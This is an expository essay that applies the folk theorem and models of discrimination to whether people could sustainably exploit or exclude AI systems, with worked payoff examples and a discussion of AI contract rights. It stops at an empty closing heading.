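# The folk theorem and whether social arrangements that exclude AI can last

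## What repeated games and the folk theorem say

The folk theorem is a result in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. It concerns parties who deal with each other repeatedly. If they care enough about the future, almost any division of the gains between them, equal or very lopsided, can persist, because the others can later punish anyone who departs from it.

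Some economists and philosophers think morality is an arrangement of this kind, a body of rules that people keep because others would respond badly if they didn't. On that view, the theorem implies that people could keep moral rules with one another while exploiting AI systems, and that no individual would gain by behaving differently.

### One game, played once and played repeatedly

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play an early version of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. In the usual version, two players, here called Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

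| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Binmore (2007) stresses in *The Origins of Fair Play* that a payoff stands for whatever a player consistently pursues. It can therefore represent something other than money, and players need not be selfish.

Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game.

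According to Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future*, Flood and Dresher's two players both cooperated in 60 of the hundred rounds and played the equilibrium, mutual defection, in only 14. Flood concluded that game theory had failed as a description of behaviour. John Nash, after whom this kind of equilibrium is named, disagreed. He replied that the two people had in effect played one long game, in which a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to what the other player has done. One such plan is to cooperate until the other player defects, and then to defect in every later round.

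Game theorists now call the single interaction the stage game and the whole sequence a repeated game. To add up payoffs over the sequence, they use a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and as 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. Skyrms finds two readings of δ already in Nash's remarks. Players may care less about later payoffs, or there may be a constant probability δ that another round will take place.

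Suppose that Ann and Ben both follow Nash's plan of permanent retaliation. If Ann goes on cooperating she gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If she defects she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains Ann 2 now and loses her 2 in each later round, and at δ = 1/2 all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the present one. If δ is read as the probability that the two will meet again, a 50% chance after each round is just enough to sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives the general condition that the one-time gain from departing from the agreement must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the difference between the agreed payoff and the payoff under punishment.

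A threat deters a player only if the other player would carry it out. The stricter standard of subgame perfection therefore requires the players' strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points where somebody has already broken the arrangement. Permanent retaliation meets this standard in the prisoner's dilemma, because once each player expects the other always to defect, defecting is the best either can do. For the same reason, defecting from the first round onward is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

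### The range of arrangements that can last

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are two equilibria of the repeated game among a great many. Two limits mark out the range.

A division must be feasible, meaning the players can reach it as an average of the stage game's outcomes. For instance, Ann and Ben could take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each.

It must also give each player at least their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. We find Ann's by working out the most she can earn against each of Ben's possible actions and taking the lowest figure. She can get 5 if Ben cooperates and 1 if he defects, so her minmax payoff is 1. No player has to accept less than their minmax payoff, because they can always respond as well as possible to what the others are doing.

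According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, every feasible division that gives each player more than their minmax payoff can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, under mild conditions. It is called a folk theorem because several game theorists worked it out independently in the early 1950s and it circulated unpublished for some time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits Robert Aumann with the first full formal analysis of infinitely repeated games.

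The early version has a very short proof. Each player has a part to play in producing a chosen division, and if anyone deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The player gains once but loses in every later round, so the total loss exceeds the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

The same argument can sustain an unfair division. Suppose that Ben cooperates in every round, while Ann defects in the first three rounds of every five and cooperates in the other two. Ann averages 4.2 and Ben 1.2. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 a round. Ben would much prefer equal treatment, but he can't get it by changing his own moves, and 1.2 is better than 1. He is most tempted to defect in the fifth round, when he could get 5 instead of 3 and avoid three coming rounds of getting 0. He keeps cooperating only if δ is about 0.95 or higher, whereas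 equal cooperation needed only 1/2. This degree of exploitation therefore requires much more patience from Ben, the player being exploited.

The short proof has a gap because punishing can hurt the punisher. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a game in which a player must accept a payoff of −2 a round to hold the other to 0. One way to make players carry out such a punishment is to punish those who fail to do so, and then those who fail to punish them, with longer and longer punishments. But players who discount the future give little weight to the later rounds of a long punishment, and in that game the scheme fails.

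Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the difficulty with a milder punishment. After anyone deviates, the players return to an equilibrium of the stage game and stay there, which is in everyone's interest once everyone expects it. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that they are also subgame perfect. The result is narrower, since it covers only divisions that every player prefers to the stage-game equilibrium. This restriction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection gives both players exactly their minmax payoffs. In other games, the stage-game equilibrium payoffs can be much higher than the minmax payoffs.

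Fudenberg and Maskin showed that credible punishments can still support the whole range of outcomes. With two players, if either departs from the arrangement, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to it. If either stops punishing early, the count restarts. Both go through with the punishment because it is the quickest way back to the arrangement.

With three or more players, there may be no way for everybody to minmax everybody else at once, and the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs: 1 if all their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they then get 0 themselves, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring "full dimensionality",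 which means that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level has as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to raise one player's payoff without also raising everyone else's, so the group can punish a player for a while and then permanently give the punishers a little extra. They regard the games that violate the condition as "quite degenerate", and it is hard to think of a realistic interaction between people, or between people and AI systems, in which everyone's interests coincide that exactly.

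Other assumptions matter more in practice. If both players know which round is the last, they both defect in it, because neither can be punished afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game with a fixed end, a small chance that one's opponent is irrational in a suitable way brings back roughly the same range of equilibria.

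The standard theorem also assumes that everyone sees what everyone else does. Wolitzky notes that under this assumption, cooperation needs no more patience in a large group than in a small one. But Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when observation is noisy, rewards and punishments lose nearly all their effect as (1 − δ)N/K grows large, where N is the number of players and K is the number of bits of information about their conduct. This would matter for a rule against dealing fairly with AI, because enforcing it would require someone to notice violations.

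Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who would all suffer from a punishment may agree to call it off. When players foresee this, fewer cooperative arrangements can hold in many games.

### What can last and what will arise

The folk theorem describes a set of equilibria but doesn't explain how players reach one. Its proofs assume that players already know which equilibrium they are playing and expect the others to play it too. Wolitzky acknowledges this assumption and mentions that Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call it the problem of the "missing choreographer". *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* (2022) draws the same conclusion for anthropology, that the principle cannot by itself predict what people will do and that a society still faces the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

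If societies drifted towards efficient arrangements, they would abandon mutual defection, but Ann's exploitation of Ben could persist. No other pattern of play would raise Ben's average payoff without lowering Ann's.

*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) treats the hard question about repeated games as how a society settles on one of their many cooperative equilibria. Binmore thinks this is the role of morality, and that fairness evolved as a way to select an equilibrium. On this account, a social contract is a set of shared understandings that lets people coordinate on one equilibrium of what Binmore calls the game of life. It has to be an equilibrium because no one outside the game can enforce anything else, and even police officers and judges are players with their own incentives.

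Binmore goes further and argues that human fairness norms share a common structure. Using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, he says people judge as if they were bargaining without knowing which party they would turn out to be. The economist Robert Sugden, replying to Binmore's 2006 lecture, doubted that people judge this way. Drivers at a crossroads, for example, let the first arrival go first because they have learned to expect it of each other, and they don't need to imagine a bargain. Gintis (2006) objects on different grounds, arguing that folk-theorem equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players, and that morality rests on evolved emotions, including a readiness to divide the world into insiders and outsiders.

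Sugden's account may well be closer to how most everyday rules arise, but the disagreement matters less here because both accounts let a convention pick one equilibrium out of many, and neither guarantees the weaker party more than its minmax payoff. That payoff is what a player could hold on to if everyone else turned hostile, so a player with little power has a low one. Binmore openly accepts that fairness norms that work are ways of balancing power and do not replace it.

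The same problem arises in contractarianism, the view that moral rules get their force from an agreement among self-interested parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry explains that a party to such an agreement must be able to contribute something, or at least to threaten disruption. This requirement may exclude animals and people with severe disabilities, which many critics find unacceptable. Without some constraint on the starting point, the terms may amount to what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

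Changing the rules of the game can also change the floor. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) reports an experiment in which players with a secure place could guarantee themselves €0.10 a round by defecting. When the rules allowed some players to be replaced and left sitting out, those players' minmax payoff fell to zero. Fair equilibria existed under both sets of rules, but replacement added worse ones.

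### Exclusion, exploitation and inclusion

If Ann is a person and Ben is an AI system, the lopsided cycle is an example of exploitation, which means dealing with an AI on terms that leave it little better off than its minmax payoff. Exclusion is broader and covers any arrangement in which people keep cooperative rules among themselves but do not extend them to AI systems, whether they exploit those systems or refuse to deal with them. The folk theorem is hardly needed to explain refusal, which, like mutual defection, can be an equilibrium at any level of patience because neither side gains by offering cooperation that the other will not return. Inclusion means that people deal with AI systems on secure terms that leave those systems a substantial share of the gains.

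All of this assumes that an AI system is a player, with its own payoffs and with responses that others have to take into account. If it is, exclusion and inclusion can both be equilibria among sufficiently patient parties, and punishment can sustain either one equally well. People can shun someone for dealing fairly with a machine, just as they can shun someone for cheating a neighbour. Since exclusion would then be one equilibrium among many, the remaining questions are what would select it and whether it could last.

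## A worked example: two people and an AI

A small game shows what exclusion and inclusion each need to last. Ann and Ben are now both people. In every round they play the prisoner's dilemma with each other, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

Ann and Ben also each deal separately with the same AI system. Working for Ann for one round costs the AI 1 and produces something worth 4 to her. After she receives it, she decides how much to pay the AI. If the AI idles instead, neither of them gets anything from the deal. The AI's deal with Ben works the same way. All three players see everything that happens and have the same discount factor, δ.

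If Ann and the AI met only once, she would have no reason to pay once the work was done. The AI would foresee this and not work, so they would miss out on a joint gain of 3. Harbaugh and To (2014), in *Opportunistic discrimination*, call this kind of game a "one-sided prisoner's dilemma" because only one party can cheat. They use it to show how a firm can profit from cheating a minority while treating the majority fairly.

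### A wage that no court enforces

Suppose that Ann pays a wage of w after each round's work, and that the AI will never work for her again if she once pays less. If she is going to cheat, she does best to pay nothing. That gains her w once and costs her 4 − w in every later round, so she keeps paying if

w ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (4 − w),

which simplifies to w ≤ 4δ. The AI will work for any wage that covers its cost of 1. It needs no patience, because the payment comes in the same round as the work. Any wage from 1 up to 4δ can therefore be an equilibrium.

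A wage of 1.1 requires a δ of at least 0.275, and a wage of 2 requires at least 0.5. Splitting the gain equally would require a wage of 2.5 and a δ of at least 0.625. A higher wage for the AI requires more patience from Ann, because she saves more by cheating and has less to lose afterward.

The AI's threat is credible. If it expects Ann never to pay again, idling is its best choice, and if she expects it never to work again whatever she does, she has no reason to pay. Idling without pay leaves both sides at their minmax payoffs, as mutual defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. Manea (2016) confirms in *Repeated Games* that in such cases Friedman's milder punishment can sustain every division the theorem covers.

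Employers and workers can be in a similar position. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, studied jobs in which a court cannot verify the worker's performance. They found that many agreements on wages and bonuses can be self-enforcing as long as the employment produces a strictly positive surplus, and that the surplus can be divided in different ways.

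The exploitative wage in this example is 1.1. It leaves the AI with 0.1 a round from each person, barely above its minmax payoff of 0, while Ann and Ben each get 2.9. Ann and Ben also get 3 each from cooperating with one another, so each makes 5.9 a round.

If the AI stops working for Ann, she loses 2.9 a round and it loses only 0.1. Whether the AI could use this to force its wage up depends on how Ann would respond. Suppose her strategy is to pay 1.1 whenever the AI works, however often it has refused before. If the AI idles for ten rounds, it misses ten payments and returns to the same wage. Ann can't gain by changing the wage on her own either. The AI already works for 1.1, so paying it 2 would just cost her an extra 0.9 a round.

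Suppose instead that Ann would permanently raise the wage to 2 as soon as the AI refused to work. The AI would then refuse for one round, giving up 0.1, to get 1 a round instead of 0.1 from then on. It would gain from this at any δ above 0.1, so a wage of 1.1 would no longer be an equilibrium. The theorem permits Ann to respond to refusals in this way or to ignore them.

Ben can also affect what the AI earns. A wage of 3 needs δ of at least 0.75 if only the AI punishes underpayment. If Ben stops cooperating with Ann as well, her best way to cheat is to cheat both of them at once. She gains 5 immediately (3 from the unpaid wage and 2 from defecting on Ben) and loses 3 in every later round (1 from the AI's work and 2 from Ben's cooperation), so a δ of 0.625 is enough to sustain the wage. The general idea comes from *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990),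 which worked out when firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily than firms that meet in one. Ben could also use his cooperation against the AI, by withdrawing it from anyone who treats the AI well.

### Secure terms that raise output

So far Ann has had no way to bind herself. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this is also true under current law, because AI systems cannot make enforceable contracts. Anyone who deals with an AI system can refuse to pay it, and its owner can take anything it earns. They propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for harm.

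The paper illustrates the effect of a contract with a buyer and a seller who face the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as Ann and Ben. Once a court will order damages, a party who takes what the other provides and gives nothing in return ends up with 2 instead of 5. Keeping the bargain yields 3, so both keep it.

Suppose Ann can commit to a wage of 3, and an AI with this security produces 7 instead of 4. The AI now gets 2 a round from her and she gets 4. The assumed rise in output is 75%. For comparison, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* cites an estimate that Russian industrial output rose by 39% to 86% after the abolition of serfdom, though an AI may not respond to security as a serf would.

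Ann got 2.9 from exploiting the AI, so she gains an extra 1.1 a round by giving it secure terms. This difference is g, the gain from fair dealing. It is what one person gains or loses per round by giving an AI secure terms instead of exploiting it, before other people react. When g is positive, Ann and Ben would each switch to secure terms for their own benefit, so exclusion can last only if other people react.

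Ben can react by no longer cooperating with Ann. Let L, the value of human cooperation, be what a person loses per round when another person stops cooperating with them. Here L is 3 − 1 = 2. Suppose Ann and Ben have an understanding that people pay the AI 1.1, and that if either of them departs from this, the other will defect on them forever.

If Ann gives the AI secure terms, she gains 1.1 in this round and every later one and loses 2 in every later one. That suggests she will hold back if δ is at least 0.55. But Ben cannot react until the next round. Since she is about to lose his cooperation anyway, she may as well defect on him in the same round, which brings her 2 more, once. She therefore holds back only if

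g + 2(1 − δ) ≤ δL.

The term 2(1 − δ) spreads the single gain of 2 over all the rounds so it can be compared with g. With g = 1.1 and L = 2, the condition becomes 3.1 ≤ 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.775. Adding up Ann's payoffs gives the same answer. In the round when she switches she gets 9 instead of 5.9, and in each later round she gets 5 instead of 5.9. If δ is the chance of another round, exclusion holds when the two people meet at least 4.4 times on average, counting the present round, while ordinary cooperation between them needs only 2 meetings.

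The AI's threat to idle no longer does much to deter Ann from cheating it, because it would still gain by accepting binding terms from her afterward. If Ben ignored such cheating, Ann could pay the AI nothing in one round while he was still cooperating, then move to binding terms and defect on him in the next. Deterring this would require a δ of about 0.83. The figure of 0.775 is right only if Ben punishes any departure from the wage of 1.1, whether below or above it.

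Patience cannot sustain exclusion if g is at least as large as L, because the most Ben can take from Ann each round is no more than she gains by including the AI. This would happen if an exploited AI produced only 3. Ann would get 1.9 from exploiting it and 4 from secure terms, so g would be 2.1, and she would include it however long she expected to know Ben.

For the same reason, refusing to deal with AI at all is harder to maintain in this game than exploiting it. Once binding terms are available, a person who has been refusing can get 4 a round by offering them, and loses only 2 when Ben stops cooperating.

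Enforcement is harder in a society of two than in a larger one. Suppose Ann cooperates with ten people each round, all of whom would shun her for including the AI. She would then lose 20 a round instead of 2, though she could also defect on all ten when she switched. The condition becomes 1.1 + 20(1 − δ) ≤ 20δ, which holds when δ is at least about 0.53. Shunning by many people can therefore enforce the rule even when the gain from breaking it is considerable.

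This depends on people correctly finding out who includes AI. In *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, Thomas (1998) considers two markets in which firms collude, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad result that looks like cheating. If firms treat the markets separately, collusion ends in both with a probability of 1/16. If a bad result in either market ends collusion in both, the probability is 7/16. People who make their cooperation with each other conditional on how everyone treats AI take a similar risk, since a false suspicion that Ann includes AI would end cooperation that had nothing to do with AI.

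Enforced exclusion also leaves every player worse off than they could be. Ann and Ben each get 5.9 a round and the AI gets 0.2 in all. If both people gave the AI secure terms and went on cooperating with each other, they would get 7 each and the AI would get 4. When δ is 0.775 or more, neither person can reach that outcome alone, but they could reach it by agreeing to switch at the same time. In a larger population, a group that switched together could keep cooperating among themselves. Ben's threat also looks weaker if he and Ann can talk after she breaks the rule, because forgiving her and giving the AI secure terms too would raise his payoff from 5.9 to 7. Farrell and Maskin had this kind of renegotiation in mind.

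### When exploitation costs no output

The result depends heavily on the assumption that exploited AI systems produce less. Suppose instead that the AI produces 7 whether it is exploited or has secure terms. Exploiting it at a wage of 1.1 now gives Ann 5.9, and secure terms still give her 4, so g is −1.9.

Exploitation now needs no enforcement by other people. If Ann includes the AI, she loses 1.9 a round even if Ben doesn't mind. The two people need a δ of 0.5 to cooperate with each other, and at that level neither gains by cheating the AI out of its 1.1, even though they could fall back on secure terms afterward.

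Inclusion can still be an equilibrium, but people now have to enforce it. Suppose everyone gives the AI secure terms, and Ben will stop cooperating with Ann if she starts to exploit it. Exploitation gains her 1.9 a round, and she can again add 2 by defecting on Ben in the round when she begins. She continues to include the AI if

1.9 + 2(1 − δ) ≤ 2δ,

which requires δ to be at least 0.975. The reason for such a high figure is that the punishment barely outweighs the gain. Ann makes 7 a round while she keeps to the rule. By breaking it she gets 10.9 once and 6.9 from then on, so she has to care enough about losing 0.1 a round to give up 3.9 now. Ann and Ben would need to expect at least 40 meetings on average.

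This calculation assumes that the AI accepts an exploiter's 1.1 rather than holding out for its old terms. The threshold also depends on how many people are involved. With ten people ready to shun an exploiter, it falls from 0.975 to about 0.55, close to the 0.53 at which ten people could enforce exclusion in the earlier case. The difference between 0.775 and 0.975 is large because, when only one person can punish Ann, g is a large fraction of everything she could lose.

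### Which arrangement needs enforcing

Both arrangements are equilibria in both cases if people are patient enough. The cases differ in which arrangement relies on people punishing each other for their dealings with the AI.

| | Exploited AI produces 4 | Exploited AI produces 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A person's payoff from exploiting the AI | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| A person's payoff from secure terms | 4 | 4 |
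| Gain from fair dealing (g) | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| Exclusion by exploitation | Lasts if people punish includers and δ ≥ 0.775 | Lasts without such punishment if δ ≥ 0.5 |
| Inclusion | Lasts without such punishment if δ ≥ 0.5 | Lasts if people punish exploiters and δ ≥ 0.975 |

The thresholds of 0.5 are what Ann and Ben need for cooperating with each other.

More generally, if an exploited AI produces Q, a person gets Q − 1.1 from exploiting it and 4 from including it, so g is 5.1 − Q. People have to enforce exclusion when Q is below 5.1 and inclusion when Q is above 5.1. Ben's cooperation is worth too little to enforce exclusion when Q is 3.1 or less, because g is then at least 2, and too little to enforce inclusion when Q is 7.1 or more. Between those limits, sufficiently patient people can sustain either arrangement. An AI that produces 7 when exploited is very near the upper limit, so a slightly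 more productive one would rule out inclusion in this two-person society.

Salib and Goldstein are cautious about the sign of g. They argue that humans would lose out by giving rights to AI systems weak enough to control, because humans could otherwise force those systems to work and keep everything they produce. But they add in a footnote that bargaining even with weak systems might be worth more to humans than dominating them.

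Their own model treats humanity as a single player, as models of war often treat a country. A single player has nobody to shun it, so if the AI's behaviour is fixed, it picks whichever terms give it the higher payoff. L matters only because people are separate players who depend on one another. That dependence lets a society keep up exploitation that leaves each member 1.1 a round worse off, or fair dealing that leaves each member 1.9 a round worse off.

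Exclusion that is in each person's own interest and exclusion that people have to enforce can look identical from outside. In both, people cooperate with one another, give the AI 1.1 and never punish anybody, because an effective threat of punishment never has to be carried out. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) proves more generally that the theory places almost no limits on the behaviour one might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. A few years of observing how people treat AI would therefore not show which kind of exclusion it was.

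The two cases would differ if Ben could no longer see what terms Ann gives the AI. If g is 1.1, she would immediately switch to secure terms and still keep his cooperation. If g is −1.9, she would go on exploiting the AI.

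## The case that exclusion can last indefinitely

The economist Gary Becker argued that competition should reduce discrimination over time, because employers who turn away good workers earn less than those who hire them. Economists have since built models in which employers who discriminate earn more than those who don't. These models are about people, and some of their assumptions fit AI systems better than others do.

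### Shunning people for the company they keep

In *Spontaneous Discrimination*, Pęski and Szentes (2012) model a large population whose members repeatedly meet in random pairs. In each pair, one person is randomly chosen to be the employer and the other is the worker. Hiring always benefits both, since the worker gets a fixed wage and the employer gets a profit that varies from one meeting to the next. Everyone is either black or white, but colour doesn't affect how well anyone works, and nobody prefers one colour to the other.

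Each person also has a "social colour", a rough public record of the company they keep. When an employer hires someone, there is some chance that the employer's social colour changes to the worker's physical or social colour. When an employer turns someone down, there is the same chance that it reverts to the employer's own physical colour. Employers see only the worker's two colours before deciding.

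In one equilibrium, employers ignore colour and hire everyone. But if white employers avoid workers with a black social colour, a white employer who hires a black worker risks losing job offers when they later look for work themselves. Refusing the worker can then be more profitable, even for an employer with no prejudice.

The effect can be strong, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the wage is 1 and profits average 0.2, following an exponential distribution, so that small profits are the most common. Suppose also that 80% of people are white, everyone is very patient, and when a hire changes an employer's social colour, the new colour is equally likely to come from the worker's physical or social colour. The model then has an equilibrium in which black employers ignore colour, while white employers refuse a worker whose physical and social colours are both black unless the profit is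 at least 0.64, more than three times the average. White employers hire such workers about 4% of the time. They hire white workers with a black social colour only about 20% of the time, and they follow these rules because they fear ending up in that position themselves.

Pęski and Szentes find three kinds of discriminatory equilibrium when profits are usually small compared with wages. Whites can discriminate strongly against blacks while blacks discriminate little or not at all, the reverse can happen, or each group can shun the other. The paper mentions Minard's 1952 study of coal miners in West Virginia. White miners there were happy to sit next to black miners on the miners' buses but refused to sit next to the same men on interstate buses. Worry about what other passengers would think might explain the difference, whereas a simple dislike of black people would not.

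Much of this carries over if AI systems take the place of the black population. When only white employers discriminate, the argument does not depend on black people making strategic choices. People could therefore keep excluding AI systems in this way even if those systems never bargain or retaliate.

The argument works only if people depend heavily on each other. In the example, white employers can discriminate only if the average profit is below 0.4. Above that, they would accept so many of the hires they are supposed to avoid that a black social colour would be too small a penalty to deter them. Similarly, Ann and Ben could enforce exclusion only while the gain from fair dealing was smaller than the value of human cooperation.

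The model's fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. Black workers in the model can't offer to work for less, whereas an AI system probably could. Pęski and Szentes acknowledge that pay cuts might make discrimination harder to sustain, because more white employers would hire black workers. They suggest that discrimination could still last if hiring a black worker at a low wage did less damage to an employer's social colour. That change would make it a model of exploitation, in which people could use AI systems freely without harming their own reputations, as long as they didn't treat the systems well.

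### Whether inclusion would be stable

The folk theorem shows only that exclusion can last. An earlier draft of *Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pęski and Szentes, 2011) reaches the stronger result that ignoring colour may not last. It assumes that people occasionally switch to whatever strategy is best for them given what everyone else is doing at the time. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. When profits are usually small enough relative to wages, exactly three equilibria are stable, and all three involve discrimination.

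A little discrimination makes more discrimination worthwhile. If white employers in the example start refusing black workers whenever the profit is below 0.01, the best response is to refuse whenever it is below about 0.02. Once everyone does that, the best response is nearly 0.04, and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches 0.64. The draft begins with a town where Ku Klux Klan members punish anyone who associates with non-white people. Other residents then avoid non-white people to protect themselves, and this avoidance can sustain itself even if nobody belongs to the Klan.

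If the same holds for AI, a society that treated AI systems fairly could start excluding them after a minor scare. However, the people in this model respond to current behaviour without considering how it might change. Pęski and Szentes also point out that nobody in their model would discriminate if they knew that others couldn't observe their dealings, and they expect more discrimination in villages than in large cities.

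They also explain why skin colour can support discrimination but height cannot. Tall people have short relatives, so they can't avoid associating with short people. If almost everyone worked with AI systems every day, a rule against any contact with them would fail for the same reason, though a rule against giving them good terms could still work.

### Punishing people who do not punish

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a more general result in a paper called *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If being punished for breaking a rule is worse than keeping it, and people also punish those who fail to punish, then everyone does best to keep the rule, whatever it requires. The 2019 review *Punishment* also credits them with showing that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group. Punishment could therefore keep AI systems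 excluded even if excluding them benefited nobody.

But it isn't obvious why anyone would bother to punish. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishing leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the whole group, including people who never punish. One answer is that people who don't punish are punished themselves, but Henrich and Boyd find this unsatisfactory, because someone then has to punish those who neglect that task, and so on without end.

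Social colour avoids the regress because it is contagious. A white employer who hires a white worker with a black social colour may acquire that colour too. A single rule, to avoid people with the wrong social colour, is therefore enough to punish anyone who deals with outsiders, anyone who deals with that person, and so on. People follow the rule to protect their own standing, so it doesn't depend on public spirit.

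Pęski and Szentes compare this to ideas of pollution in the Indian caste system, under which a person who accepts food from a polluted person also becomes polluted. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), Akerlof had already modelled caste as a set of self-fulfilling expectations. People expect to become outcasts if they break the caste code or deal with someone who has broken it. If becoming an outcast is bad enough, everyone obeys, and the code can survive even if most people privately dislike it.

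In the equivalent for AI, people would avoid anyone who dealt fairly with an AI system, along with that person's customers and friends, which would require them to watch each other closely.

Exclusion is especially hard to break in the social-colour model because the model assumes that white employers who already have a black social colour gain as much as anyone else from refusing black workers. Each refusal gives these employers a chance to regain a white social colour, so people who have dealt fairly with the excluded group don't start treating each other kindly. Pęski and Szentes adopted this assumption mainly so they could draw the equilibria on a two-dimensional graph. If dealing fairly with an AI permanently ruined a person's reputation, that person would have no reputation left to protect and could deal freely with AI systems and with other includers.

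People also may not see including an AI as something to punish. According to *Punishment*, people in laboratory games pay to punish others even when no one is watching and they will never meet the offender again. But most of this punishment falls on people who fail to cooperate. The title of a 2024 experimental paper states its finding: *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. Ann cooperates with the AI when she gives it secure terms. Researchers also observe "antisocial punishment" of cooperative acts, but it is much less common. To enforce exclusion, people would probably have to see fair dealing with AI as a betrayal of other people, perhaps because it put those people out of work.

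### Cheating a group that nobody defends

Exclusion can also last without anyone punishing those who include the excluded group. In Harbaugh and To's model, a firm deals with one person each period, drawn at random from a majority or a minority group. The person first commits something, such as a loan or time spent learning the firm's methods. The firm then either shares the proceeds or keeps everything.

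Suppose the proceeds are 1 and the fair split is half each. A firm that cheats gains 0.5 once. If everyone refuses to deal with a firm that has cheated anybody, it then loses 0.5 in every later period, so a firm stays honest when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5.

Now suppose each group reacts only when the firm cheats one of its own members. With a majority of 80%, a firm that cheats a majority member loses an average of 0.4 in each later period. It stays honest with the majority if

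0.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.4,

which requires δ to be at least 0.556. The minority accounts for only 20% of the business, so cheating one of its members costs the firm an average of 0.1 a period. Honesty towards the minority alone requires a δ of at least 0.833.

If δ is between 0.556 and 0.833, the firm can stay honest with the majority but be ready to cheat the minority. Minority members expect this and stay away, so they and the firm both miss out on profitable trade. The majority could prevent this by boycotting any firm that cheats the minority. But the majority already gets fair treatment, and it would lose good business if it started a boycott over a false report. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.556, neither group can keep the firm honest without the other, so the majority has a reason to support the minority.

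Solidarity is harder still when people suspect prejudice. If they think the firm may be biased against the minority, they can take its cheating of the minority as a sign of that bias and assume that it will keep treating the majority well. Harbaugh and To show that even a small chance of such bias can leave discrimination as the only equilibrium that survives renegotiation at these intermediate levels of patience. This seems likely to apply especially to AI, since few people who saw a firm cheat an AI system would conclude that it was about to cheat its human customers.

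Legal protection for the majority can leave the minority worse off. In the example, a fine of 0.1 for cheating a majority member lowers the majority's threshold from 0.556 to 0.5, and the majority then never needs the minority's help. People and AI systems are already in roughly this position if Salib and Goldstein are right that courts enforce people's contracts but not AI systems' contracts.

Enforceable contracts for AI systems could end this kind of exclusion, because it lasts only while the firm can cheat. Such contracts would do less to end the kind Pęski and Szentes describe, in which people avoid the firm because it deals with outsiders.

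### When AI agents make up most transactions

In Harbaugh and To's model, the threshold for honesty with each group depends on that group's share of the firm's business. If AI agents came to account for 80% of transactions, the two thresholds would swap. A firm would need a δ of at least 0.556 to be honest with AI agents and 0.833 to be honest with people, so a firm with a δ between the two would gain by cheating people but not AI agents.

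That assumes AI agents find out when a firm has cheated other AI agents. Harbaugh and To extend the model to cases where some individuals don't know the firm's history. By their formula, if people are fully informed about how the firm treats people, an AI majority of 80% is still more vulnerable than the human minority when each agent has less than a 62.5% chance of knowing about past cheating of AI agents. Uninformed individuals in this version forget even their own dealings with the firm. That is an odd assumption about people, but it fits an AI system that keeps no memory between tasks.

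Many AI agents would also be trading on behalf of human owners, so cheating an agent would mean cheating its owner, who might well complain. The reversal therefore depends on AI systems trading on their own account, or at least being able to withhold business from firms that cheat them.

The social-colour model has a similar limit. With an average profit of 0.2, as in the earlier example, discrimination by whites cannot last once whites make up less than 40% of the population, because a white person's standing with other whites no longer matters enough to sustain it. Both models therefore support the lasting exclusion of AI only while people do a large enough share of their business with other people.

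### Whether people would call off the punishment

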